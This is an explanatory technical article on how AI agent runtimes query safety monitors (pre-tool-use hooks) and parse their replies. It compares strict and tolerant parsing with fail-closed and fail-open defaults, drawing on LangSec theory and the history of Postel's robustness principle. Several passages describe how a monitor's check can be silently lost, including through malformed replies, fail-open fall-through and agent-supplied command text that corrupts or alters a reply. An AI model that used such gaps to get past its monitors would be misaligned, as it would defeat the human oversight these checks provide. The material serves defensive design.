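# Strict parsing and fail-closed defaults for messages between AI agents and their safety monitors

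## How an agent runtime asks for a decision and reads the reply

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act, for example by running shell commands, editing files or querying a database. The runtime is the program that runs the agent and carries out these actions, and a tool call is a request to act. Some runtimes, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the code editor Cursor, let users add a check on tool calls. Before a call runs, the runtime sends a description of it to a monitor, which may be a short script, a web service or another language model. The runtime then waits for a decision such as allow, deny or ask the user.

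While a tool call waits for a decision, the monitor may crash, answer too late, or send a reply the runtime cannot read. Strict parsing and fail-closed defaults are the cautious ways to handle these failures. Strict parsing accepts only replies that match a stated format exactly, while tolerant parsing repairs, guesses at or ignores the parts that do not match. A fail-closed default blocks the call when the check fails, and a fail-open default does not. A bug in the monitor therefore stops the agent's work under a fail-closed default and silently removes the check under a fail-open one.

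### One tool call from request to result

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to check that a project's tests still pass. The model picks `npm test`, the usual command in a JavaScript project, but it cannot run the command itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model only emits a structured request, containing a tool's name and arguments, and other software performs the operation and returns the result. A monitor depends on this separation because there is always a moment after the model makes the request and before the other software acts on it.

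At that moment the runtime looks for a hook that applies. A hook is the point at which a runtime calls an outside program, and people use the same word for the program at the other end. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives this particular point the name `PreToolUse`. Users can narrow a hook to certain tools or commands, so a script that exists to catch file deletions need not even start for `npm test`. If the hook does apply, the runtime sends it a message whose core looks like this:

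`{"tool_name": "Bash", "tool_input": {"command": "npm test"}}`

The message is written in JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the Internet standard for JSON, defines an object as a collection of name/value pairs inside curly brackets. Here `tool_name` has the value `Bash`, a program that interprets shell commands, and the value of `tool_input` is another object. The full message also includes the working directory, a session identifier and the current permission mode.

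A script can reply through two channels. One is its exit code, a number the program returns when it ends. Under the convention in *Exit Status*, from GNU's Bash documentation, zero means success and any other number means failure. Some numbers indicate specific causes: 127 if the shell did not find the command, 126 if it found the command but could not execute it, and 128 plus the signal's number if a fatal signal ended the program. Agent runtimes add their own meaning to exit code 2, which denies the call in Claude Code and, according to Cursor's *Hooks*, in Cursor. Exit code 1, the conventional Unix failure code, does not count as a deny, and Anthropic warns people who write policy hooks about this.

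The script can also reply by printing a JSON object with a decision and a reason. Claude Code recognizes four decisions at this point: allow, deny, ask and defer. Defer pauses the call so that a surrounding application can resume it later. A web service has no exit code, so it replies with an HTTP status and a response body. A model that serves as the monitor also returns its decision as JSON.

*The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the parallel standard from TC39, the committee behind JavaScript, notes that JSON supplies only syntax and that the parties exchanging a message must agree separately on what it means. A schema records part of that agreement in a form a machine can check: which fields a message may contain, which it must contain, and what values they may hold. JSON Schema is a language for writing schemas, and a program called a validator checks documents against them. The IETF draft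 standard *JSON Schema* (2026) also treats a schema as a grammar for a language of JSON documents, which is close to how language-theoretic security (LangSec) approaches all input.

If the hook returns allow and no other rule blocks the call, the runtime runs `npm test` and returns the output to the model. If the hook returns deny, the runtime drops the call and gives the model the reason. If several hooks examine the same call and disagree, Claude Code ranks deny above defer, defer above ask, and ask above allow.

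### Failed replies and silent ones

So much for replies that arrive and make sense. The others fall into six types:

- The monitor never starts. Someone mistyped the path to the script, or forgot to make the file executable.
- The monitor crashes. It starts, hits an error and ends with an exit code that means neither success nor deny.
- The monitor times out. Claude Code's usual limit is 600 seconds for scripts and web services and 30 seconds for a single prompt to a model, and it discards the output of a script or web service that reaches the limit.
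- The monitor sends text that the runtime cannot parse, for instance JSON with a bracket missing.
- The monitor sends valid JSON that breaks the schema. The decision field is absent, or it holds a number where the schema demands text.
- The monitor sends a value that the runtime does not know, such as "refuse" where the runtime recognizes only "deny".

The last two types overlap if the schema lists every permitted value. They are distinct if the schema requires only text, or if the monitor and the runtime were written in different years and use different vocabularies. For example, Claude Code's `PreToolUse` hooks once returned "approve" or "block", and the runtime still translates those words into "allow" and "deny". A runtime without such a translation could not interpret the reply, even though it expressed a genuine decision.

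A script can also contradict itself, because it replies through both its printed output and its exit code. If it prints an allow decision but exits with code 2, Claude Code follows the exit code and blocks the call.

The six types differ in how much information they give. A missing script gives none about `npm test`, but a reply with one missing bracket may well contain the word "deny", which anyone reading the log could see. Much of the appeal of tolerant parsing comes from replies like this.

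A monitor that is working correctly can abstain, which means it sends a valid reply that gives no decision on the call. A monitor that looks for a few dangerous commands will abstain on nearly every call. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation searches for recursive deletions. If it finds none, it prints nothing and exits with code 0, and the documentation says that "staying silent doesn't approve" the call.

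A hook that fails can be just as silent as one that abstains. The exit code separates the two in easy cases, because an empty reply with code 0 is an abstention and an empty reply with code 127 means the hook never ran. It does not help when a faulty script ends early with code 0. Anthropic describes a subtler case on Windows, where file paths reach the hook with backslashes. A script that searches those paths for a folder name between forward slashes never finds a match, so it abstains on the files it was supposed to guard. Neither strict parsing nor a fail-closed default can catch this, because every reply is well-formed and no check fails.

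### Two choices, four combinations

How strictly to read a bad reply is a separate question from what to do with the tool call if the reading fails. The two are easy to confuse because a "strict" runtime sounds like one that also blocks the call.

The JSON standards do not settle whether a parser must reject malformed input. TC39 says that a conforming processor should not accept input that breaks the grammar, but Bray permits a parser to accept "non-JSON forms or extensions". Although the two documents are meant to define the same syntax, a developer who promises to "parse JSON" has not specified how the parser will handle a reply with a stray comma.

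The choices interact, for example, when a monitor's reply begins with a greeting that the user's shell prints whenever it starts. The rest of the reply may be a valid JSON object with a deny, a valid one with an allow, or an object that breaks off before the decision. In this example, the tolerant parser skips text around a JSON object but does not fill in a missing decision.

| Parsing and default | Greeting, then deny | Greeting, then allow | Greeting, then a broken-off object |
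|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, fail-closed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Strict, fail-open | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Tolerant, fail-closed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Tolerant, fail-open | Blocked | Allowed | Not blocked |

Strict parsing with a fail-closed default never lets through a call that the monitor objected to. However, it also blocks `npm test`, which the monitor allowed, because the reply contained a greeting. The same strict parser with a fail-open default produces arguably the worst row in the table, in which the runtime discards a denial that any reader would recognize. Strict parsing alone adds no safety here because it only makes more replies count as failures, and the default determines whether that is good or bad.

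Tolerant parsing with a fail-closed default looks best, since it recovers both decisions and blocks the call when there is no decision to recover. With a fail-open default, tolerant parsing still recovers the deny, and only the truncated reply lets the call through unchecked. But the table makes both tolerant rows look better than they should, because the stray text in it is a harmless greeting. If the surrounding text contained a second JSON object with a different decision, the parser would have to pick one.

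The table leaves out one outcome, in which a runtime treats unexpected text as an abstention. Claude Code does this when a script prints a greeting before its deny decision and exits with code 0. The deny is lost, and a setting that blocks on failure does not apply because the runtime has not registered a failure. Parsing rules therefore determine whether a reply counts as an abstention or a failure, and lenient rules can undo a fail-closed default.

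### Falling through and approval

A runtime that fails open often lets the call fall through to its ordinary permission rules, as it would after an abstention, so a call that isn't blocked may still not run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks hooks first, followed by rules that deny certain calls, rules that require asking the user, the session's permission mode, rules that allow certain calls, and finally a callback in the surrounding application, if one exists.

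Suppose an agent tries to run `npm test` in the mode that asks about shell commands. If the hook crashes or abstains, the developer gets a prompt showing the command and decides whether to proceed. If the hook returns allow, the tests run without that prompt. However, according to Anthropic, rules that deny the call or require asking the user still apply after a hook allows it.

The difference between a crashed hook and an approving one shrinks as the ordinary rules become more permissive. The prompt for `npm test` includes an option not to ask again, which saves a rule that allows the command in future. Once that rule is saved, a crashed hook and an approving hook lead to the same result for that command. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, the same is true of almost every call, because the runtime approves nearly everything that reaches the permission mode. The exceptions are calls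 that match a deny rule, which is blocked in every mode according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, calls that match a rule requiring a prompt, and a short list of actions that no mode approves automatically.

This is a concern because Anthropic also recommends hooks for checking calls that an allow rule or `bypassPermissions` would otherwise approve. People who follow that advice rely on the hook where falling through protects them least.

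A call can also be blocked after a hook fails. The `dontAsk` mode turns every prompt into a denial, so an `npm test` call that falls through to it does not run without an allow rule. "Fail-open" describes only what a failed hook does to a call. Whether the call runs depends on the checks after the hook.

### Who causes a bad reply

The most mundane cause is an accidental bug, such as the mistyped path, the greeting from the shell, or a script that relies on a helper program missing from the user's machine. These bugs tend to show up immediately and on every call, so Anthropic advises users to watch for an error notice the first time a policy hook runs.

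An overloaded service is different because the monitor may contain no mistake. It returns an HTTP error, drops the connection or answers after the time limit, but might have given a proper decision on the same call a minute later. Such failures are likely to cluster, and one busy monitor can affect many agents at once.

The third cause is text from the agent that ends up inside the reply. Monitors often quote the command when they explain a decision. JSON uses quotation marks to delimit strings, so Bray's standard requires a program to escape any quotation mark, backslash or control character inside a string, usually by putting a backslash in front. A script that skips this step works for `npm test` but breaks on a command with a quoted commit message. Anthropic's sample scripts build their JSON with `jq`, which does the escaping.

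This can happen without anyone intending harm. But the agent's text now influences the form of the reply, and the agent may have copied that text from a web page or file that a stranger wrote. The reply can become unreadable or, worse, stay readable but no longer mean what the monitor's author intended. A model that serves as the monitor is exposed in a similar way, because it reads the agent's text before writing its reply.

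A tolerant parser that searches for a decision among stray words is useful if those words are a greeting, but if they came from the agent, it may pick up a decision the monitor never made. The risk of a fail-open default also depends on the cause of the failure. A mistyped path breaks the check on every call, harmless or dangerous, whereas a command whose contents break the reply does so only on particular calls, and whoever shapes the command can partly influence which ones. The runtime usually cannot tell these situations apart, because it receives only a reply that does not parse.

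## The theoretical case for strict parsing and denial by default

Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec), an approach that took shape around 2011, argue that a program should reject malformed input rather than guess what it means. They write mostly about network protocols and file formats rather than AI agents, but their argument applies whenever one program acts on a message from another, including when a runtime receives an unreadable reply from a monitor. The argument doesn't cover what should then happen to the tool call, which a principle from 1975 addresses.

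### Recognizing a message before using it

Code that acts on a message makes assumptions about it. A line that compares the decision with "deny" assumes that the message contains exactly one decision and that its value is text. *The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) describes the danger using a notation from correctness proofs, P {Q} R, which means that if P holds before the code Q runs, R holds afterwards. If a message creates a different condition, P′, the code still runs, but the proof no longer covers what it does. Anyone who can choose the message can look for a P′ that makes the code do something useful to them.

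Programmers cannot recheck every such condition on every line, so the parser has to establish them all for the code that follows. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, a co-founder of LangSec, says that other engineers design for stated conditions, such as a maximum wind speed for a bridge, while a parser has to withstand any input.

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the LangSec approach, which treats valid input as a formal language. A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly those strings. A recognizer checks whether any given string belongs to the set. For a monitor's reply, the set might include `{"decision": "deny"}` but not the same text with a greeting in front.

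*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) lists three properties a parser should have. It is sound if it accepts only strings in the language, complete if it accepts all of them, and terminating if it always finishes. Strict parsing requires both soundness and completeness. A tolerant parser that skips greetings is unsound with respect to the stated format, while a parser that rejects a valid deny because of an extra space, which JSON allows between its elements, is incomplete.

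The timing of the checks also matters. Suppose a runtime reads a reply as it arrives, finds an allow, and starts `npm test`, but the message then breaks off in the next field. The runtime can still reject the message, but the tests are already running. LangSec calls a program like this a "shotgun parser" because its checks are scattered among the code that processes the message. The remedy, summed up in the slogan "Full Recognition Before Processing", is for the recognizer to read the whole message and accept or reject it before any other code uses any part of it.

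### How little computing power a decision needs

Some languages are harder to recognize than others. The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by expressive power, and each class in his hierarchy corresponds to a type of machine. Regular languages need only a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Context-free languages can nest structures to any depth, so the machine also needs a stack to match each closing bracket with its opening one. Context-sensitive languages need more memory than that, and the most general class needs a Turing machine, the standard model of an all-purpose computer, which may run forever on an invalid message instead of rejecting it.

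Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a format should require as little computing power as its job allows, and that the parser should have no more power than the format requires. Their reason is that someone who finds a bug in the parser can use whatever power it has.

A reply with three permitted values is at the bottom of this hierarchy. If the message consists only of the word "allow", "deny" or "ask", a finite-state machine can recognize it with eleven states, including one for input that can no longer match. The machine changes state with each letter it reads and accepts only if the whole message is a permitted word. Wrapping the word in a flat JSON object, allowing spaces between the elements or adding a free-text reason requires more states but no stack. Even nested objects need no stack if the format fixes a maximum depth.

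A programmer could therefore check such a reply with a regular expression, a compact pattern for a regular language. Bratus and colleagues add that the pattern must be anchored at the start and end of the string. An unanchored search for "deny" would also match the word inside an explanation, the kind of tolerant reading that strict parsing is meant to exclude. They also warn against using regular expressions for data with unlimited nesting, such as arbitrary JSON.

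A runtime will probably use a general JSON parser and then check the result, which is compatible with the theory. Sassaman and colleagues call JSON "arguably the closest to our recommendation" for exchanging nested data between programs. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues ask only that parsing the JSON and validating it against a complete schema remain separate steps, and that both finish before the application's logic starts.

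### When anyone can prove that two parsers agree

The monitor and the runtime often come from different people and use different software to write and read JSON. Each should decode the other's messages as intended. In their 2011 technical report, Sassaman and colleagues write this requirement as D(E(M)) = M, where M is the intended message, E is the sender's encoding and D is the receiver's decoding. The requirement is violated if, for example, the monitor encodes a denial and the runtime decodes it as an abstention.

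One way to rule out such disagreements is to prove that two grammars G and H define the same language, L(G) = L(H). Whether a program can always decide if two grammars are equivalent depends on the class of grammars.

| Class of language | Machine that recognizes it | Can a program always tell whether two grammars are equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Stack machine with one possible move at each step | Yes, in principle |
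| Unambiguous context-free | Stack machine with at most one way to accept each string | Open problem |
| Context-free in general | Stack machine that may have several possible moves | No |
| Context-sensitive and above | Linear-bounded automaton or Turing machine | No |

*Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved* (2022) points out that most unambiguous grammars are not deterministic. The technical report therefore overstates the case when it merges two of these rows by stating that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic. *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (2023) calls the equivalence of unambiguous grammars "a recognised open problem". Palindromes, for example, each have only one structure, but a machine reading from left to right cannot tell when it has reached the middle. A designer who wants provable agreement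 therefore needs a deterministic grammar, not just an unambiguous one.

Even when equivalence is decidable, checking it may take unreasonably long. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar, 2018) reports that the complexity of the problem for deterministic context-free languages "remains far from clear". The best known upper bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input. Momot and colleagues concede that developers can hardly verify their parsers by checking equivalence, and recommend generating parsers from the specification instead. Equivalence is much easier to check for regular languages. According to *Languages of Boundedly-Ambiguous Vector Addition Systems with States* (2025), it can be decided in polynomial time for unambiguous finite-state machines, which include all deterministic ones.

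Undecidability means that no single method works for every pair of grammars, but some pairs may still be easy. Schmellenkamp, Zeume and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars*, built a tool that handles a large portion of the grammars in data from educational software, even though the technical report claims that no "80/20" engineering approximation is possible for undecidable problems. Nobody had designed those grammars to defeat the tool, so the result is weak evidence about hostile input, but it is evidence against the idea that undecidability makes checking pointless.

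For simple formats, automated comparison already finds disagreements between implementations. ParDiff, a tool described at the tenth LangSec workshop, extracts finite-state machines from two implementations of a protocol and compares them. It detected 41 logical bugs across 14 protocols with two implementations each.

The monitor writes and the runtime reads, so containment is a better first test than equivalence. Containment means that the runtime accepts everything the monitor can send. It is decidable for regular languages, but the technical report notes that it is undecidable for deterministic context-free ones, which is another reason to keep decisions flat. Two parsers can also accept exactly the same strings yet extract different values from them, so the report compares the structures that parsers build as well as the strings they accept. When only three words are permitted, a person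 can check their meanings by hand.

### Seven ways to mishandle input

Decidability is the more striking half of LangSec, but the other half may matter more in practice. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, which appeared in 2016, sorts input-handling errors into seven types:

- shotgun parsing
- input-handling code with more computing power than it needs
- an input language more complex than deterministic context-free
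- different interpretations of the same input language
- an incomplete specification
- a field that serves more than one purpose
- permissive processing of invalid input

Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities recorded in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. They attribute 13 of these mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input or failing to reject it, but none to an overly complex input language. Their estimate may be too high because they judged bug reports by their own taxonomy, and one library is a small sample. Still, the pattern suggests that most of the benefit comes from rejecting bad input early. Even a very simple decision format can help little if the runtime acts on replies that don't conform to it.

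Permissive processing is the error closest to tolerant parsing. It can be accidental or deliberate, as when a program accepts a malformed message because some popular program sends it. Momot and colleagues say a program should reject a message with illegal content rather than discard the illegal part, and should reject a message with a missing ending rather than complete it. This rules out the two obvious repairs to a monitor's reply, which are removing a greeting and adding a missing bracket.

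They give two reasons against correcting malformed input. Attackers like to use the correcting code, because it can turn harmless-looking input into something else. Correction also defeats outside checks, since a third party cannot tell which malformations are malicious and which the receiver will fix. Someone auditing a log of monitor replies would have the same difficulty, because the log shows the replies as they arrived, but their meaning depends on how the runtime repaired them.

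If a program has to support a sender that breaks the format, they prefer to amend the specification to include the variation. Claude Code does something similar when it translates the old words "approve" and "block", because it adds two known values and does not guess at unknown ones. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) likewise proposed revising Postel's advice to be liberal in what one accepts.

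Momot and colleagues advise against using special values to signal absence, which gives a field a second purpose. They suggest adding a separate field or leaving the optional element out. But if an empty reply counts as an abstention, the empty string belongs to the language, and a sound and complete recognizer must accept it. Strict parsing therefore cannot catch a faulty script that exits early with code 0 and no output. Requiring an explicit word for "no opinion" would exclude the empty string from the language, so the parser would reject an empty reply.

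### Rejecting the reply leaves the call waiting

In most LangSec examples, the rejected message is itself the request, so a server that drops a malformed packet takes no action, which is usually safe. A monitor's reply is different because the request is a tool call that arrived separately and is still pending. If the runtime discards a malformed deny, it has handled the reply correctly by LangSec standards, but it still has to decide whether to run `npm test`.

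*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The default is no access, and the protection mechanism identifies the conditions under which to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

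One argument for denying access by default is that nobody will consider every object in a large system carefully, so it is safer if the neglected ones are inaccessible. The other is that mistakes are easier to notice, because a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, and a user who cannot get at a file soon complains. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, a fault tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use because nothing stops working.

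Applied to a monitor, the principle means that the runtime runs a call only if it receives a valid allow. A crash, a timeout and an unreadable reply therefore all block the call. The runtime doesn't need to work out what went wrong, and it usually can't. This extends the original principle, since Saltzer and Schroeder had design and implementation mistakes in mind rather than slow web services. But their principle of "complete mediation", which requires a check on every access, explicitly covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a monitor is likely to be unavailable.

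Denial by default in the 1975 sense requires more than a fail-closed setting. The monitor, or the rules behind it, would have to list what may run. Anthropic's sample hook instead looks for recursive deletions and abstains on everything else, so a dangerous command that its author forgot never triggers a fail-closed setting.

Failing closed also has drawbacks, some of which Saltzer and Schroeder name in the same paper. They count "unauthorized denial of use" as a type of security violation, alongside unauthorized release and modification of information. With a fail-closed runtime, anyone who can break the monitor's replies can stop the agent's work. Another of their principles, psychological acceptability, calls for protection that people will use routinely and correctly. People may not do so if a hook keeps blocking `npm test` for no good reason. The argument about quick detection also depends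 on somebody being there, and if an agent works unattended overnight, a block may go unnoticed until morning. Even then, a wrongly blocked action is easier to notice than a wrongly allowed one. Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings".

### What a valid reply does not guarantee

Even if the runtime recognizes every reply perfectly and blocks the call whenever it can't, problems remain on either side of the parser.

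*LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) separates processing flaws from forwarding flaws. In a processing flaw, a program mishandles its own input. In a forwarding flaw, it passes input to another system, which parses it correctly and acts on it. The standard example is a website that pastes a visitor's text into a database query. No parser has a bug, but the visitor gains access to functions that the developers never meant to offer. Poll concludes that forwarding flaws would remain even if developers eliminated every parser bug, and that some shotgun parsing seems unavoidable because the back-end system has to do some parsing of its own.

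A monitor that quotes the agent's command without escaping it has a flaw of this kind. If the command alters the reply but leaves it valid JSON, a strict parser will accept the altered reply. Poll's remedies are to use structured data instead of strings and to mark which data is trusted using types, the labels a programming language uses to tell kinds of data apart. Building the reply with a tool such as `jq`, as Anthropic's samples do, applies the first remedy. It protects the reply as the monitor writes it, which the runtime's parser cannot do.

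The tool call raises a harder version of the problem. A JSON parser treats `npm test` as just a string, but Bash treats it as a program, so a monitor that judges the command has to understand it as Bash will. In their technical report, Sassaman and colleagues argue that intrusion detection systems, which watch the input to another program for attacks, must process that input the same way the program does, and that verifying the match can be undecidable. They do not regard adding such a monitor to a weak system as "a viable solution".

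That verdict seems too sweeping for a monitor that need not understand everything. The report itself describes Dejector, which accepts a database query only if its structure matches one on a list of known good queries, so it doesn't have to recognize every bad one. This comes close to expressing Saltzer and Schroeder's principle as a grammar. But it works only where someone can list the acceptable requests in advance, and a coding agent may have good reason to run commands that nobody listed.

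The specification can be wrong too. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 and finds several in which the input was valid. It distinguishes the inputs a program is supposed to accept, L2, from the smaller set it handles correctly, L3. An input in L2 but outside L3 passes validation, and the program then mishandles it, as when a properly formatted wallpaper image sent Android phones into an endless reboot. Closing the gap requires either narrowing the grammar or improving the code. A runtime's schema could have the same gap if it permits a decision such as "defer" but the application around the runtime has no way to resume a paused call.

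Ali and colleagues also report that, as far as they know, developers have not adopted LangSec much, and that nobody has studied how usable its tools are. This matters less for a three-value reply than for a PDF file, because an ordinary schema validator can do most of the checking for the reply.

Finally, strict parsing can't catch a wrong verdict in a well-formed message. "Allow" and "deny" are both valid messages whatever the command does, so a recognizer can't determine which is correct. Sassaman and colleagues write that a provably correct parser greatly reduces what an attacker can reach but "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable". If the monitor misjudges a destructive command and returns a well-formed "allow", even a strict, fail-closed runtime will treat it as permission.

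## What Internet standards learned from tolerating malformed messages

When a runtime skips a greeting or adds a missing bracket, it follows the advice to tolerate malformed messages, which guided Internet engineers for decades. Jon Postel, who edited the early specifications of the Internet's core protocols, had written this advice down by 1979, and engineers came to call it the robustness principle. Few of its critics deny that it was useful while the Internet was young, but they object to its effect on protocols over time. Their argument took more than twenty years to reach its present form.

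### Postel's advice and the problem it addressed

The advice appears in the RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol Specification* (1979), which describes IP, the protocol that carries packets between networks. Postel expected different people to write IP software independently and acknowledged that they might interpret his text differently. He therefore asked that programs send well-formed packets but accept any packet they could interpret, including those with "technical errors where the meaning is still clear". The RFC Editor's *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980) repeats the paragraph, and its companion, *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), shortens it to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from ...".

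Allman (2011), in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, explains why this was attractive. Engineers on the Arpanet, the Internet's predecessor, had struggled to make independently written programs work together, and they expected the Internet to be much larger. Such programs are most likely to communicate if every sender follows the narrowest reading of an ambiguous rule and every receiver accepts the widest.

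The IETF (1989), the body that develops Internet standards, extended the rule to every layer of the network in *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, or RFC 1122. The text around the slogan is much more cautious and tells programmers to assume that the network is full of "malevolent entities" sending the most damaging packets they can design. It recommends counting and logging abnormal messages. It also allows settings that accommodate other people's faulty software, but recommends that the defaults follow the official protocol. Its example of tolerance is modest. If a specification defines four error codes and a fifth arrives, the software may log the unknown code, but "it must not cause a failure".

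*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) quotes a 1996 version of the robustness principle that tells programs to discard faulty input silently when in doubt. Suppose a monitor replies "refuse" to a runtime that recognizes only "deny". Under the 1979 wording, the runtime could treat the reply as a denial because its meaning is clear. Under the 1989 wording, it would log the unknown word and keep working, and under the 1996 wording, it might silently discard the reply. None of the three versions covers what happens to the tool call that is still waiting. Blocking the call would be compatible even with the rule about the fifth error code, since a runtime that refuses one action hasn't broken down.

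People still disagree about what Postel meant. In *OT*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, Levine (2024) reports that people who knew Postel say he wanted receivers to be liberal where a specification is ambiguous, not where the input is wrong. This account is secondhand and doesn't quite fit the 1979 text, which allows errors as long as the meaning is still clear.

### Early objections

*On the Design of Application Protocols* (Rose, 2001) describes how tolerance can hide a bug. A new program with a fault at first communicates with only some of the programs already in use. If those programs tolerate its errors, nobody notices the fault and the new program spreads. Several other faulty programs spread in the same way, and their faults are widespread by the time they all encounter stricter software.

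Rose recommends explicit consistency checks, even though they take extra work. BXXP, a protocol framework he helped design, gives each message a sequence number, a length and an end marker, and he reports that this redundancy catches most programming errors. He also warns that default values, which let a sender omit a value, tend to encourage mistakes. A runtime that reads an empty reply as an abstention relies on such a default.

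Sendmail, the mail server Allman wrote, used to "fix" sender addresses that lacked a domain name by adding the local one. This worked in most companies but failed on servers that hosted mail for many organizations, and it gave people little reason to correct the software producing the bad addresses. The repair depended on the local domain being the right one, much as a parser that accepts stray text around a decision depends on that text being a harmless greeting.

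Allman also gives examples of excessive strictness, such as websites that reject email addresses containing a plus sign, which the standard permits. He would accept an overlong line in an email but reject a certificate containing characters outside its permitted alphabet, because those might indicate an attack. He concludes that engineers should apply the principle "in moderation".

Sassaman and colleagues agree that balance is needed but think it is possible only in simple message formats. Their patch replaces "be liberal" with "Be definite about what you accept". They defend accepting the fifth error code because its field has a fixed length and doesn't affect how the program reads the rest of the message. They also argue that nobody can judge whether a damaged message is "still clear" from that message alone, because that depends on what other messages the sender might have meant.

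An unknown decision in a flat JSON reply is about as easy to parse as an unknown error code, so their defense applies to the runtime's parser. It doesn't apply to the tool call, because a decision determines what happens next, whereas an error code usually reports something that has already happened.

### From "maximally strict" to maintenance

The most forceful attack on Postel's maxim came in a draft by Martin Thomson, *The Harmful Consequences of Postel's Maxim*. Thomson (2015) proposed that protocol designs and implementations "should be maximally strict". He preferred fatal errors even for minor, recoverable problems, especially if they might indicate a bug. He acknowledged, however, that "unreasoning strictness can be detrimental" and left the right level to the engineer's judgment.

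*I-D Action* (2017), a message on an IETF mailing list, objected to a later version. It accepted failing on bad input but argued that programs should treat undefined input agnostically. Unlike bad input, which breaks a rule, undefined input may follow a rule written after the receiving program shipped.

By March 2018, Thomson had dropped the slogan about maximal strictness. In *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018), he argues that the mistake is believing specifications can't change. If a specification really is frozen, he writes, tolerance is "logical, even necessary", so the solution is to keep the specification up to date.

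One of his examples is JSON, the format that agent runtimes use for decisions. Its original specification omitted important details about Unicode, number encoding and repeated field names, and programmers filled the gaps in different ways. A later format, I-JSON, prohibited the troublesome parts, but few parsers adopted it because it isn't fully interoperable with ordinary JSON.

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the long-term design of the Internet, then took over the draft. In *Harmful consequences of Postel's principle*, a participant signing as Deborah (2019) told routing engineers that calling the principle harmful in general would itself be harmful. In the discussion *deprecating Postel's principle- considered harmful* (2019), Barry Leiba suggested that people's views of the principle depended on which layer of the network they worked on. Another participant blamed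 "blindly adhering" to the principle rather than the principle itself. Two years later, Thomson (2021) still took a firm position in the abstract of *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, writing that maintained protocols "can, and should" avoid the principle.

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2022) changed the draft's title, added a section on where its advice does not apply, and blamed only some interpretations of the robustness principle. The IAB published it as RFC 9413 in June 2023. The RFC distinguishes robustness against software defects and attacks, which it calls necessary, from tolerance of unexpected input, which it describes as "no longer considered best practice in all scenarios". It is informational rather than a binding standard, and the IAB's approval was "broad but not unanimous".

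### How a tolerated error becomes a requirement

In RFC 9413, Thomson and Schinazi describe a feedback cycle they call protocol decay. Programs that implement a protocol drift apart through bugs, unplanned uses or unclear specifications. To keep them working together, developers add code to accept other programs' variations or to avoid sending anything that another program mishandles. The errors no longer cause visible trouble, so nobody fixes them. Eventually so many programs contain an error that every new program has to accommodate it, which engineers call being "bug-for-bug compatible". The error then becomes part of the protocol in practice, even if the specification forbids it.

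One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, although the standard allowed extensions in any order. These servers were widely used, so developers of client software had to put a non-empty extension last. The servers were too strict rather than too lenient, so the example shows that a mistaken strict check can also become entrenched if everyone else adapts to it.

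Thomson and Schinazi think protocols tend to settle in one of two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developer has to fix it, so most programs remain compliant. If most are tolerant, the faulty program works, and later programs have to tolerate its faults too. In practice, new programs are tested against the ones already in use, whose behavior can override the written specification.

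Tolerating malformed messages causes problems mostly for people who arrive later. A new developer has to discover the unwritten rules by reverse engineering, and may find that two groups of existing programs have diverged too far for one program to support both. Established programs also become harder to change because they accumulate workarounds. Errors that might have revealed a flaw in the specification stay hidden. According to Thomson's drafts, engineers took more than six years to rewrite the specification of HTTP, the protocol for fetching web pages, to match actual practice.

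Thomson and Schinazi base this account on long experience and a few well-chosen cases rather than measurements. They write that it "appears" from observing widely used protocols that there are two stable states, and they don't estimate how often or how quickly decay happens.

### Deliberate intolerance and its conditions

RFC 9413 recommends active maintenance as the remedy. When developers find a case that the specification doesn't cover, they report it, the community agrees on an answer, and everyone updates both the text and the software. Often the specification needs no change, and the best fix is to contact the developer of the faulty program. Developers who can't avoid a workaround should document it along with a plan for removing it. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* is an example of such maintenance. It gathers decades of scattered changes to TCP into one new standard.

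Maintenance requires people to notice errors, and this is why RFC 9413 defends "virtuous intolerance", which means producing a fatal error when something unspecified happens instead of trying to recover. It attaches several conditions:

- The specification must clearly support the strict behavior. Otherwise developers may invent workarounds or split into camps.
- Enough programs must be strict that a new one is likely to meet them early.
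- The error must reach somebody who can fix it, preferably in a message that explains the problem.
- People must be able to update the software in reasonable time.

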